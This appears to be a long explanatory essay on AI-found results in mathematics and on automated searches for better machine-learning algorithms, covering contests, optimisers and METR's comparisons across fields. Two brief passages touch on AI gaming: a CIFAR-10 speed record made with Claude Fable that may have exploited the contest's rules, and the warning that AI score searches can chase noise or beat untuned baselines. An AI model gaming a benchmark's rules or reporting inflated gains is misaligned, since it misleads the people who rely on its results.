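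Any counterexample must map two different points to the same point. A complete one therefore consists of three polynomials and the coordinates of two points, and a computer algebra program can check it. But finding one by blind search would be hopeless. Three polynomials of degree 7, a moderate size, have 360 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 sets to test.

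Mathematicians also had reasons to expect no counterexample. They had proved the conjecture for all polynomials of degree 2 and, in two variables, for degrees up to 100. Many tried to prove the remaining cases, and several published flawed proofs.

This is the clearest case of a shallow result that people had missed. Stating the question and checking the counterexample require no mathematics newer than the nineteenth century, although finding the counterexample may have required newer ideas about where to look.

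### An algorithm that most experts thought impossible

In the 3-SAT problem, a computer must decide whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition mentions three yes-or-no variables, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every setting of n variables takes 2^n tests. By 2019 researchers had algorithms that took about 1.307^n steps, or about 4 × 10^11 for 100 variables instead of 10^30.

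In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. If so, researchers might lower the base of the running time below 1.307, but they could never get it arbitrarily close to 1. Many other results about what computers cannot do quickly depended on this assumption.

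In October 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published algorithms that refute it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. The algorithm takes roughly 2 to the power c × n × log log n / √(log n) steps, where c is a constant. Since √(log n) grows faster than log log n, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows.

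It does so extremely slowly. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the formula gives no improvement over 2^n at 65,536 variables, and it halves the exponent only at 2^256 variables, or about 10^77. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked through the algorithm's actual settings and found that it searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. Fortnow adds that the method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

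The result still matters for the question of missed ideas, because people soon found much simpler versions. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared with 92 references and the label "Human understanding: some parts". Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave an 18-page proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, which, according to Cook (2026), they call "elementary and self-contained". They say the main ideas behind their constructions are their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore approaches.

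An 18-page elementary proof suggests that the idea was shallow, and it may have been shallow for most of the 27 years since Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the hypothesis. In October, a reader of the first AI papers might have thought it was deep. A model's first proof of a result can be long and hard to read because of how the model found it, even if the result has a simple proof.

People probably missed this algorithm partly because they believed it did not exist. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) contains notes on why people believe such algorithms do not exist, which Gasarch wrote two years earlier and published in November because they had become dated. For several problems, the first reason listed is that many people have worked on them without success. Gasarch wrote that this was not mathematical evidence but was worth noting. Years of failure are weaker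 evidence if most of those people were only trying to lower 1.307 a little.

### The cheapest way to connect a network

Suppose a government wants to connect 1,000 towns by cable and knows the cost of each of 10,000 possible links. The cheapest set of links that connects every town is a minimum spanning tree. Otakar Borůvka published a method for finding it in 1926, and in 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan published one whose average running time grows only in proportion to the number of towns and links. Their method uses random choices and works like this:

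1. Each town picks its cheapest link. These links all belong in the answer, because the town must connect to the rest somehow and has no cheaper way to do it. Treat towns that are now connected as one town. Each merged town contains at least two old ones, so doing this twice leaves at most 250.
2. Toss a coin for each remaining link to decide whether to keep it, which leaves about 5,000. Use the whole method again to find the cheapest network among those.
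3. Go back to the full list and look at the two ends of each link. If the network from step 2 already joins them by a path on which every link is cheaper, delete the link.
4. Use the whole method again on the links that survive.

Step 3 deletes nearly all the links. Suppose the coins are tossed in order of cost, starting with the cheapest link. A link survives only if the cheaper links kept so far do not already connect its ends. If a surviving link's coin comes up heads, the link becomes part of the network from step 2. That network has at most 249 links, and getting 249 heads takes fewer than 500 tosses on average, so on average fewer than 500 links survive.

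The original problem has 11,000 towns and links in total. It leads to two smaller problems, one with 250 towns and about 5,000 links and the other with 250 towns and fewer than 500 links. Together these have about 6,000 towns and links, and the problems they lead to have about 3,250. Because the totals keep shrinking, the total work is a fixed multiple of the original size.

For decades nobody could match this speed without random choices. The best known bound was larger by a factor of α(n), which is at most 4 for any network that could exist. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) calls removing that factor a huge open problem. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it.

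Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution in November 2026. They write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on a mix of its Ultra and Max effort settings. They checked the result, then simplified it.

People may already have had a linear-time algorithm without knowing it. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method without random choices and proved that no other could be faster by more than a constant factor, but nobody knew how fast it was. If the new algorithm only compares costs, as the usual form of the problem requires, then theirs has run in linear time all along, although nobody had proved that this speed was possible.

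The problem looks shallow, since people had known a fast random method for 31 years and researchers could simplify the AI's solution soon after they got it. But it is hard to be sure until others work out which parts of the solution are new. The practical gain is tiny, because a factor of at most 4 matters less than how well a programmer writes the code.

### Linear programming

Deciding how much bread and cake a bakery should make from limited flour, eggs and oven time is a linear programming problem. Companies solve much larger ones to plan flights and deliveries. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that a computer can always solve such problems in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But the number of arithmetic steps in his method also depends on how many digits the numbers have, so a price of 3.14159 can require more steps than a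 price of 3, even if the products and ingredients are the same.

A strongly polynomial algorithm avoids this because its number of arithmetic steps depends only on how many quantities and limits there are. In November 2026 OpenAI published one that its AI had found. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The mathematician Stephen Smale included it in his 1998 list of problems for the next century.

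The other big problem concerns the simplex method, which people have used since the 1940s. The bakery's possible plans form a shape with flat faces, and the method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best plan. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether n − d moves are always enough to get from any corner to any other on a shape with n faces in d dimensions. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a shape that needs about 5% more. Researchers then focused on whether some fixed power of n and d would always be enough, and OpenAI's AI proved that it would not.

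Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, describes two open online collaborations he ran that did not solve their problems. Polymath3 worked on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010, and Polymath10 worked in 2015 and 2016 on the sunflower conjecture, which concerns how many sets a collection can contain before several of them must overlap in exactly the same elements. OpenAI released solutions to both problems on the same day.

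The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is 57 pages long, according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI has not disclosed the prompt, the computing time or how much people guided the work. Unlike the Jacobian counterexample, this one is too large to write out in full. Huiberts asked an AI for the size of the smallest shape in the proof and got a dimension of 10^(10^19). She also points out that the result has little practical relevance, because real versions of the simplex method use tricks that the conjecture does not cover, such as slightly changing the limits.

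An important step toward solving the linear programming problem may have come only months earlier. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (February 2026) concerns walks that can cut through the inside of the shape in certain directions. It proves that the number of moves needed depends only on the numbers of quantities and limits, and does not grow too fast with them. An equally efficient way to choose each move would have given a strongly polynomial algorithm. Whether or not OpenAI's AI used this result, it shows that people were getting close, and the problem may have been much easier by the spring of 2026 than it was in 1980.

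I would not class either of OpenAI's solutions yet.

 It is too early to tell how much of either was new.

### Faster multiplication and practical algorithms

In October 2026 OpenAI published a method for matrix multiplication with an exponent of 2.25, or a tiny amount above it. The record exponent had fallen only from about 2.3755 in 1990 to 2.3713 in 2024. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI's result comes with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

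That is a drop of about 0.12, or 29 times the total progress of the previous 34 years. A drop that size would have taken nearly 1,000 years at the earlier rate, so it would easily count as a large jump by AI Impacts' definition. For a grid of width 10,000, the new exponent would cut the number of steps by a factor of 3, all else being equal, but methods with record exponents are rarely practical.

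*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Fortnow's catalogue of the results from the same batch in theoretical computer science and related fields, also lists a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps, which many experts had thought was the limit. The catalogue repeats OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean version could have issues.

AI has also designed algorithms for everyday problems. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) described a type of problem to models, such as how much stock a shop should order, and asked for an algorithm. The models had a fixed amount of computing power and a single, untuned prompt. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched or beat the best existing method on almost all the test cases without seeing them beforehand. These algorithms are probably shallow, since one short session produced them, but each solves only a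 narrow problem.

In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, that solves certain problems about structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. Structured lattices are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The result may matter for security, because some encryption meant to resist quantum computers depends on problems of this kind being hard. An example of quasi-polynomial time is n^(log n) steps. For n = 1,024 that is 2^100 steps, which is far fewer than the 2^1024 steps of an algorithm that takes 2^n, but still far too many to run.

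The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but it expects the attack to improve. Until people know how much the attack can be improved, they cannot say whether Anthropic found the whole idea or only the first of several.

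### Two proofs on the same day

The determinant of a two-by-two grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, the two formulas also differ only in their plus and minus signs. A computer can find the determinant quickly with a shortcut that depends on terms cancelling, but the best known methods for the permanent take about 2^n steps for an n-by-n grid. In 1979 Leslie Valiant asked whether additions and multiplications alone could compute the permanent in polynomially many steps, a question known as VP versus VNP.

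On 23 November 2026 Anthropic published a proof that they cannot, and OpenAI published another later that day. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound as 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3), which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. If the constant is 1, the bound is n² for a grid of width 256, n⁴ for width 2^64, and n^10 for width 2^1000.

Aaronson writes that the two proofs seem to use similar techniques. Both compress the computation in a way he calls "highly nontrivial" and finish with diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Georg Cantor used diagonalisation in 1891 to show that no list can contain all the real numbers, by building a number that differs from the first on the list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, a large research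 programme that mathematicians developed to attack this question.

The answer needed less new theory than many people expected, but the compression step may still contain several discoveries. The release of two proofs on the same day suggests that something both companies needed had recently become available. The most obvious candidate is a strong enough model. The proofs give different bounds, so neither company simply copied the other, but one may have had its proof ready earlier and released it only when the other did.

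### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann found in 1859 that the exact distribution of prime numbers depends on the points where the zeta function equals zero. He guessed that all of these zeros, apart from some easily described ones, lie on a single line. If he was right, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. By 2020 researchers had checked more than ten trillion zeros without finding an exception, but these checks could not prove his guess.

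In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a family of related functions. Claude had earlier produced a result about the hypothesis that fell short of a proof, after an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked it to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model.

The new proof shows that a short algorithm from 1976 is reliable. Gary Miller devised it as a quick test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis was true. For a 100-digit number, the guaranteed version repeats a simple calculation with each whole number up to about 106,000. Programmers have known how to write this test for 50 years, and only the proof was missing, as with the spanning tree algorithm of 2002.

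The Riemann hypothesis is the best candidate on the list for a deep result, because it stayed open for 167 years and many great mathematicians failed to prove it. But ETH looked much harder in October than it did a month later. The Riemann proof was only weeks old in early December, so people had had little time to look for a shorter one.

### What a solve rate measures

Famous successes tell us little about how often AI fails. OpenAI's batch of 6 October is more useful because we know roughly how many problems its model tried. The batch contained 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on about 9.3% of them.

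If the 4,000 problems were a random sample of a larger collection, the rate for the whole collection would very probably be within one percentage point of 9.3%. At AI Impacts' rate for notable conjectures, 1 in 170 per year, people would take about 16 years to solve 9.3% of a list.

But the problems were not a random sample of any well-defined set. OpenAI may have chosen problems with clear statements and computer-checkable answers. People have also already failed to solve open problems, so we can infer little from the rate about results nobody has thought to ask for. "Progress" can be much less than a solution. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error.

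The rate also differs from the share of problems the model could ever solve. Suppose it could solve 20% of the problems but solved each of those only half the time. One attempt at each problem would solve 10% of them, and a second would raise the total to 15%. If it could solve only 10% but always succeeded on those, a second attempt would add nothing. Running the model again on the same 4,000 problems would help tell these cases apart.

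Older lists have the advantage that nobody chose their problems to suit AI. People had fully solved four of Smale's 18 problems before 2026. AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture by August of that year. The Riemann hypothesis and strongly polynomial linear programming followed in November, and Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) also mentions a computer-generated proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. AI has solved at least as many of the problems in one year as people did in the previous 28. But famous lists attract a great deal of computing power, so the comparison partly reflects where companies chose to use it.

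The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of about 100 less famous problems. People solved 13 between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In the first eight months of 2026, AI settled one problem and half of a second, and the mathematicians Ma, Tang and Xu settled another. At the old rate, three or more results would occur in eight months about 13% of the time, so by August the list was only weak evidence of faster progress.

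For most lists we also don't know how many attempts failed. If a company tries 1,000 problems and announces ten solutions, readers see only the successes. Companies can hide successes too. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or describe their methods, because attackers could use this information. A week earlier, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that he took rumours of such discoveries seriously because many earlier rumours about mathematical breakthroughs at the companies had proved correct. Until the companies publish the details, outsiders cannot judge whether the attacks are short or what they depend on.

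### Tao's long tail

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems that vary widely in difficulty. In remarks that Cunningham and Shetty quoted in April 2026, Terence Tao said AI had helped solve about 50 of them and about 600 remained. He thought AI was good at working through this long tail and "knocking off the easiest of the problems".

Tao compares AI tools to jumping machines let loose in a mountain range. They can jump two metres, higher than any person, so they quickly clear all the lowest walls. Human mathematicians climb more slowly, but they leave markers and identify useful intermediate stages. Tao said AI tools had been "really bad at creating partial progress". He expected the next big advance in the models to get them over a few more walls.

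The autumn results partly fit this picture. A new AI model solved many problems at once and failed on more than 90% of those it tried, as the apple-picking model would predict. But the sunflower conjecture, one of Erdős's best-known problems, and the Riemann hypothesis were hardly among the easiest. They may have been easy for an AI, even if people found them hard, but if every problem an AI solves counts as easy, no result could ever contradict Tao. It would be fairer to have experts rank a list of problems by difficulty before an AI tries them, and then check whether it mostly solves the easier ones.

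AI has also made the sort of partial progress that Tao found lacking. In the summer of 2026, Aaronson wrote in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that he was most excited by an AI proof that computing the permanent takes at least about n² log log n steps, slightly more than the n² numbers in the grid. OpenAI's October batch included a stronger bound for a related question, how large a determinant must be to express a permanent. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP followed in November. Nobody has shown that each result helped with the next, but together they look more like gradual progress than a single leap.

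The most important of these problems, P versus NP, remains unsolved. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) illustrates it with the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group quickly, but nobody knows a much faster way to find one than trying every group. The question is whether a fast method exists for this and thousands of similar problems. Fortnow does not expect AI to settle it soon, and wrote in November that solving it needs new techniques that AI will not come up with by itself.

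His own record is a reason for caution, because in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of the proofs in his papers, and less than five years later it was finding proofs itself. Aaronson is nearly certain that no fast method exists. He lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

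## What AI has found when searching for better learning algorithms

By early December 2026, nobody had published an AI-found learning algorithm nearly as important as the transformer. AI was settling famous problems in mathematics, but most of its published improvements to machine learning were gains of a few per cent. People began automating this search long before language models existed. Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, dates his first programs for it to a thesis from 1987, when computing cost about 100 million times as much as it does now. He adds that people nevertheless invented the most widely used learning algorithms.

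### Evolution from simple arithmetic

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a computer could invent machine learning from almost nothing. The researchers gave it 65 operations of the kind people learn by the end of high school, leaving out derivatives and everything specific to machine learning. Each candidate program had one part that set up the memory, one that made a prediction, and one that changed the memory after being given the right answer. The main test was to tell apart two kinds of CIFAR-10 picture, each shrunk to between 8 and 256 numbers.

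The search imitated biological evolution, starting with a population of empty programs. At each step it picked a few at random, copied the best one with a small random change, and discarded the oldest program in the population. Each processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second.

Good programs were extremely rare. On the easy task of learning a weighted sum of eight numbers, only about one random program in ten million did better than the standard method, even though the researchers had fixed the program's length and allowed only the operations a solution needs. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task, and its advantage grew on harder ones because it could build on partly successful programs.

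In another experiment, each candidate program had to learn 100 different tasks, with the right answers generated by small neural networks. The evolutionary search produced a two-layer neural network together with backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each parameter should change. The researchers helped the search by allowing only the operations that such a network uses. In a larger run on pictures, with far fewer restrictions, the best program classified 84.1% of test pictures correctly, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer network that people had designed. It used several known techniques, such as adding noise to the input.

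That run used 10,000 processes, which at the speeds above could test roughly ten trillion programs in five days. The search still did not get past what researchers had known for years, partly because of its design. Real and colleagues point out that their programs handled one example at a time, which ruled out techniques that work on batches, and that evolution had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately.

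### Lion

Later searches started much closer to the best existing methods. Many looked for a better optimiser, the part of a learning algorithm that sets how far to move each parameter at each step. It uses the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The usual optimiser, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of the gradient's square. It divides the first by the square root of the second.

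Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, ran an evolutionary search that started from AdamW and used 45 mathematical functions. The search took about 3,000 days of computing time on Google's AI chips. They also tested two million random programs, and the best of those was much worse than AdamW.

The search produced an optimiser named Lion. It keeps only one running average, mixes it with the latest gradient and uses only the sign of the result, so every parameter moves up or down by the same amount. The evolved program computed the sign by dividing a number by the square root of its square, which gives 1 or −1. The search began with AdamW, which already divides by a square root, so Lion is only a few edits away from it. After the search, the researchers removed an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and other steps that made no difference.

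Lion's main function has six lines. If each line uses one of 45 functions and two of, say, five variables, it takes about 10 bits to specify, so the whole program takes about 60 bits, plus a few numerical settings. There are about 10^18 programs of that length. Each search run generated at most 300,000 programs, so a run could hardly have found Lion without a good starting point.

Small tests were often misleading. Each trial took less than 20 minutes on one chip, while training the models Lion was meant for could take more than 10,000 times as much computation. In half of 50 search runs, programs soon began doing better on the small tasks but worse on larger ones. So the researchers put promising programs through a series of tests, each about ten times as large as the one before.

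In one image-recognition experiment, Lion matched AdamW with a fifth of the compute, and Google adopted it for a system that ranks search advertisements. But on language models with up to 7.5 billion parameters, Lion predicted text no better than the usual optimiser, though it scored slightly higher on other language tasks. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers, recommends testing an optimiser especially carefully across model sizes if it was found by a search on small tasks.

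### A rule for learning by trial and error

Researchers at DeepMind (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025) searched for a better reinforcement learning rule. The one they found, DiscoRL, is a neural network that takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change.

The network started with random values, so the rule was useless at first. Many agents then used it to learn, each in its own game. The researchers calculated how a small change to the rule would have improved the agents' performance, made that change and repeated the process. The agents also produced extra predictions to which nobody had assigned a meaning. As the rule improved, some of these came to anticipate important events, such as large rewards.

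The researchers found the first version using 57 Atari games, then used it unchanged to train new agents on two collections of games and puzzles that had not been part of the search. They found a second version using 103 games and other simulated environments. In their tests, the discovered rules beat or came close to the best existing methods, and the rules improved as the researchers added more environments. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier, weaker rule that was found using only toy problems but worked to some extent on Atari games. That search also found a version of bootstrapping, in which an agent uses a later prediction to correct an earlier one.

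DiscoRL is the best evidence so far that an automated search can find a general learning rule that competes with the best human designs. But the rule is not an algorithm short enough to fit on a page, and researchers tested it only in games and simulated worlds. People also supplied the neural-network agents and the gradient-based training method, so the search replaced only one part of a familiar design.

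### How much people had already supplied

Muon, an optimiser that people developed in 2024, treats the change to each layer as a grid of numbers and evens it out so that a few strong patterns do not dominate. In *OPTScientist*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to look for a better optimiser. One agent suggested hypotheses, another turned them into programs, a third tested the programs and a fourth reviewed the results.

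The winning algorithm, RS-MR, reached an error 0.57% lower than Muon's on a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and used only 0.39% more memory for its records. It rescales each row of the grid before applying Muon's main operation, and it makes smaller changes in blocks where recent gradients are inconsistent.

The agents wrote their programs in a special language that already contained Muon's main operation, as well as row scaling and adjustments by block. The researchers' short example program in this language rescales the rows and then applies Muon's operation, as RS-MR does, although they may have written it after the search. AdamW's error in the same test was about 12% higher than Muon's. Other studies found much smaller differences, so AdamW may have been poorly tuned in this test.

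These searches did best when people gave them most of the solution at the start. *AutoML-Zero* constrained its search the least, but its best programs performed far worse than the methods of the time. Lion and RS-MR were competitive with good optimisers because the searches that found them started from such optimisers. Neither of those two searches could have found an algorithm that works without gradients, and Byrnes's missing algorithm might be one.

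### Research by language-model agents

Language models can propose changes to any part of a program, so they do not need a special list of operations. In AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind (2025), Gemini models write changes and automatic tests select the best. AlphaEvolve made one routine for multiplying matrices 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The routine must have taken about 5% of that time. Cunningham and Shetty mention that AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

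Both are valuable to Google, which spends heavily on computing, but neither changes what Gemini learns from its data. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026, algorithms the system had improved were running in critical parts of the company's infrastructure.

In Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, an AI agent repeatedly changed the code for training a small language model. After each change, it trained the model for about five minutes on one graphics processor and kept the change if the error fell. In two days it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Together, the changes it kept cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%, or 0.6% per change on average.

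Most of the successful changes adjusted existing settings, and some just used a different random starting point. Karpathy wrote that the improvements were real and that he had missed them when tuning the program by hand, but he did not consider them ground-breaking research. He also found the agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

*Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?*, published by the company doubleAI in November 2026, describes an agent that works inside a training run. The agent examines the network while it is still learning, looks for what the network fails to learn, and then changes the data, the goal, the update rule or the network's design. Watching the network train gives the agent more information than a final score would.

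### The speed contests

In the nanoGPT contest, people compete to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight processors. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Muon, an optimizer that came out of this contest, cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, or 21%, and developers later used it to train very large models such as Kimi K2.

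METR (2026) rated how obvious the idea behind each record was:

| Rating | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Simple use of a library or change of a setting | a newer version of PyTorch |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | increasing the batch size in three phases |
| Deep | A new idea, or an unexpected one from another field | adding information about pairs of tokens to every layer |
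| Breakthrough | New research that others widely adopt | Muon |

Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person, and METR rated all four as shallow or moderate. One replaced slow loops with faster library calls and saved about 1.2%. Another combined two operations to avoid storing intermediate results and saved about 0.9%. A third improved how the processors read memory. The fourth changed two parts of the training schedule, and the AI system also found that one of the program's settings had gone unused for months.

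Four records are too few to show that AI has shallower ideas than people. About a third of the records since early 2025 contained an invention rather than a borrowed or adapted idea. If that rate applied to AI, a set of four records would contain no inventions about 20% of the time. METR also doesn't know how closely people guided the AI systems, how much computing power the systems used or how many attempts failed.

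By the same criteria, autoresearch's changes were mostly shallow, AlphaEvolve's faster routine and RS-MR were moderate, and Lion and DiscoRL were probably deep. Nothing AI has found is clearly a breakthrough yet, but that rating requires wide adoption, which takes time.

This scale does not measure depth in the technology tree. Muon relies on a decades-old numerical method, and researchers had treated gradients as grids since at least 2018, so Muon may have had depth 0 for several years before anyone found it. That makes it a good example of a missed shallow idea in machine learning, although a fairly small one. Changes that are shallow or moderate by METR's criteria produced about 21-fold of the contest's 31-fold speed-up, so a search can achieve a lot without deep ideas.

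In a similar contest, entrants compete to write the program that learns fastest, on one processor, to classify 94% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. The company Hiverge used an AI system to cut the record by about 23%, from 2.59 seconds to roughly two. It announced that experts were no longer necessary for "breakthrough results", but METR considers the improvement unremarkable compared with earlier ones in the contest. Someone using Claude Fable later claimed a time of 1.828 seconds, which the contest's organizers have not accepted, partly because the program may have exploited the rules.

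### METR's comparison across fields

Individual discoveries are weak evidence of whether overall progress has sped up, so in August 2026 METR collected public records of discoveries in several fields and looked for a change in their rate around January 2026. It counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI, so the comparison includes those where people used AI without mentioning it.

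The acceleration was sharpest for software flaws. People reported 9 flaws in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. They reported 6 in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections, in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. Reports credit AI with finding 15 of the 36 cURL flaws and at least 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws. The number of serious flaws rose less than the number of minor ones, and the number that attackers were known to exploit rose much less than the total.

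In mathematics, the number of combinatorics papers posted to arXiv each month nearly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743. METR thought discovery had probably accelerated too, but found it hard to measure.

The third group had seven series on the efficiency of algorithms, none of which showed a clear acceleration:

| Series | Progress by August 2026 | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT contest | regular records since September 2025 | five records |
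| CIFAR-10 contest | latest record about 23% faster | the latest record |
| Hutter Prize for compressing Wikipedia text | no record since October 2023 | none |
| Gurobi, a commercial planning program | 0.6% faster in 2025, after 13.1% in 2024 | none |
| MIPLIB, a library of planning problems | most improvements in 2019 and 2020 | none |
| Stockfish, a chess program | about 50 rating points a year | one 0.6% speed-up |
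| Matrix multiplication exponent | no change since 2024 | none |

The last row was out of date within two months, when OpenAI published its proof of an exponent of 2.25. The proof made no practical program faster, but it shows how quickly one discovery can overturn such a comparison.

AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain after its checks. Some of the series also change too rarely to show an acceleration within eight months. Gurobi, for example, releases a new version once a year.

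The results puzzled METR because AI had seemed good at this kind of work. In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that a fairly simple method beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at little cost. One problem was to speed up a routine used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and their version was at least 15% faster than the best human one.

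METR suggests four possible explanations. Companies may have spent more on finding flaws; Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in free use of a model for finding and fixing them. Language models may also be better at finding flaws than at improving algorithms. Companies may publish flaws but keep improvements to AI secret. Finally, the records for some fields may be worse.

Low spending would be the easiest explanation to test. In April, METR knew of no public attempt to run agents on a task like the nanoGPT contest with a very large budget. If a company spent millions of dollars on such an attempt and the records still came no faster, the other explanations would become more likely.

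The series also measure different things. One counts flaws, so 30 minor ones count as 30 discoveries. The other measures training speed, where 30 changes that each make training 0.1% faster add up to only 3%. Many small finds in a short time would therefore look like a sharp acceleration in the count of flaws but barely show in training speed.

### Why a learning algorithm is harder to test than a proof

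A proof checker such as Lean can verify whether a proof is correct, but a training run gives only a score, which depends partly on the random starting values and the order of the data. If an agent tries 700 useless changes and chance typically moves the score by 0.2% in either direction, the luckiest change will look about 0.6% better, which is as large as autoresearch's average gain. The agent can repeat promising runs to expose these false gains, but that takes more computing power.

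A fair comparison also requires good settings for the old method. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned and tested eleven optimisers, including Lion and Muon, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Earlier papers had claimed that some new optimisers were at least twice as fast as AdamW, but changing one setting in a common AdamW recipe could also double training speed. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and those that treat each parameter separately, such as Lion, averaged less than 1.2 times as fast.

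An AI that searches for better scores can make the same mistake much faster than people. If it spends 1,000 trials on its own optimiser and none on AdamW, its optimiser will probably score higher even if the two are equally good.

Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of optimisers like Muon over AdamW shrank from a factor of about 1.4 in models with 100 million parameters to 1.1 in models with 1.2 billion. They also saw the ranking of optimisers change during a single run, so stopping a trial early to save compute can lead researchers to choose the wrong one. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports a slightly larger advantage in larger models. In tests with up to 4 billion parameters, Muon needed 10 to 15% less text than AdamW, an advantage of 1.11 to 1.18 times.

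The transformer's advantage grew with scale and Muon's shrank, so a small test can underestimate or overestimate how much an algorithm will help at large scale. But large tests take far more compute. A five-minute autoresearch trial uses roughly 10^17 operations, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP uses about a billion times as many.

A series of larger and larger tests, like the one that led to Lion, saves compute but can discard the best candidate. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidates. It tests them all using one unit of compute each, then the best 100 using ten units each, the best ten using 100 units each and the winner using 1,000 units. The total is 4,000 units, compared with a million for testing every candidate at full size. But a candidate ranked 101st after the first round is dropped, even if it would have won at full size. This kind of search would almost certainly discard an idea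 like step-by-step reasoning, which does nothing in small models.

### What companies keep to themselves

A company that finds a much better learning algorithm has good reason to keep it secret, since competitors could copy a short algorithm within weeks. It would lose much less by publishing a proof about prime numbers.

AI developers have also restricted what outsiders can do with their models. According to the Claude Fable 5 system card, which METR quotes, Anthropic limited the model's help with developing the most advanced language models, including work on pretraining and on the systems that spread training across many chips. At first Anthropic didn't tell users when the model was giving them less help, but it later made the restriction visible. Public contests therefore may not show what the best models can find, and Anthropic's own staff may be able to do far more with these models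 than outsiders can.

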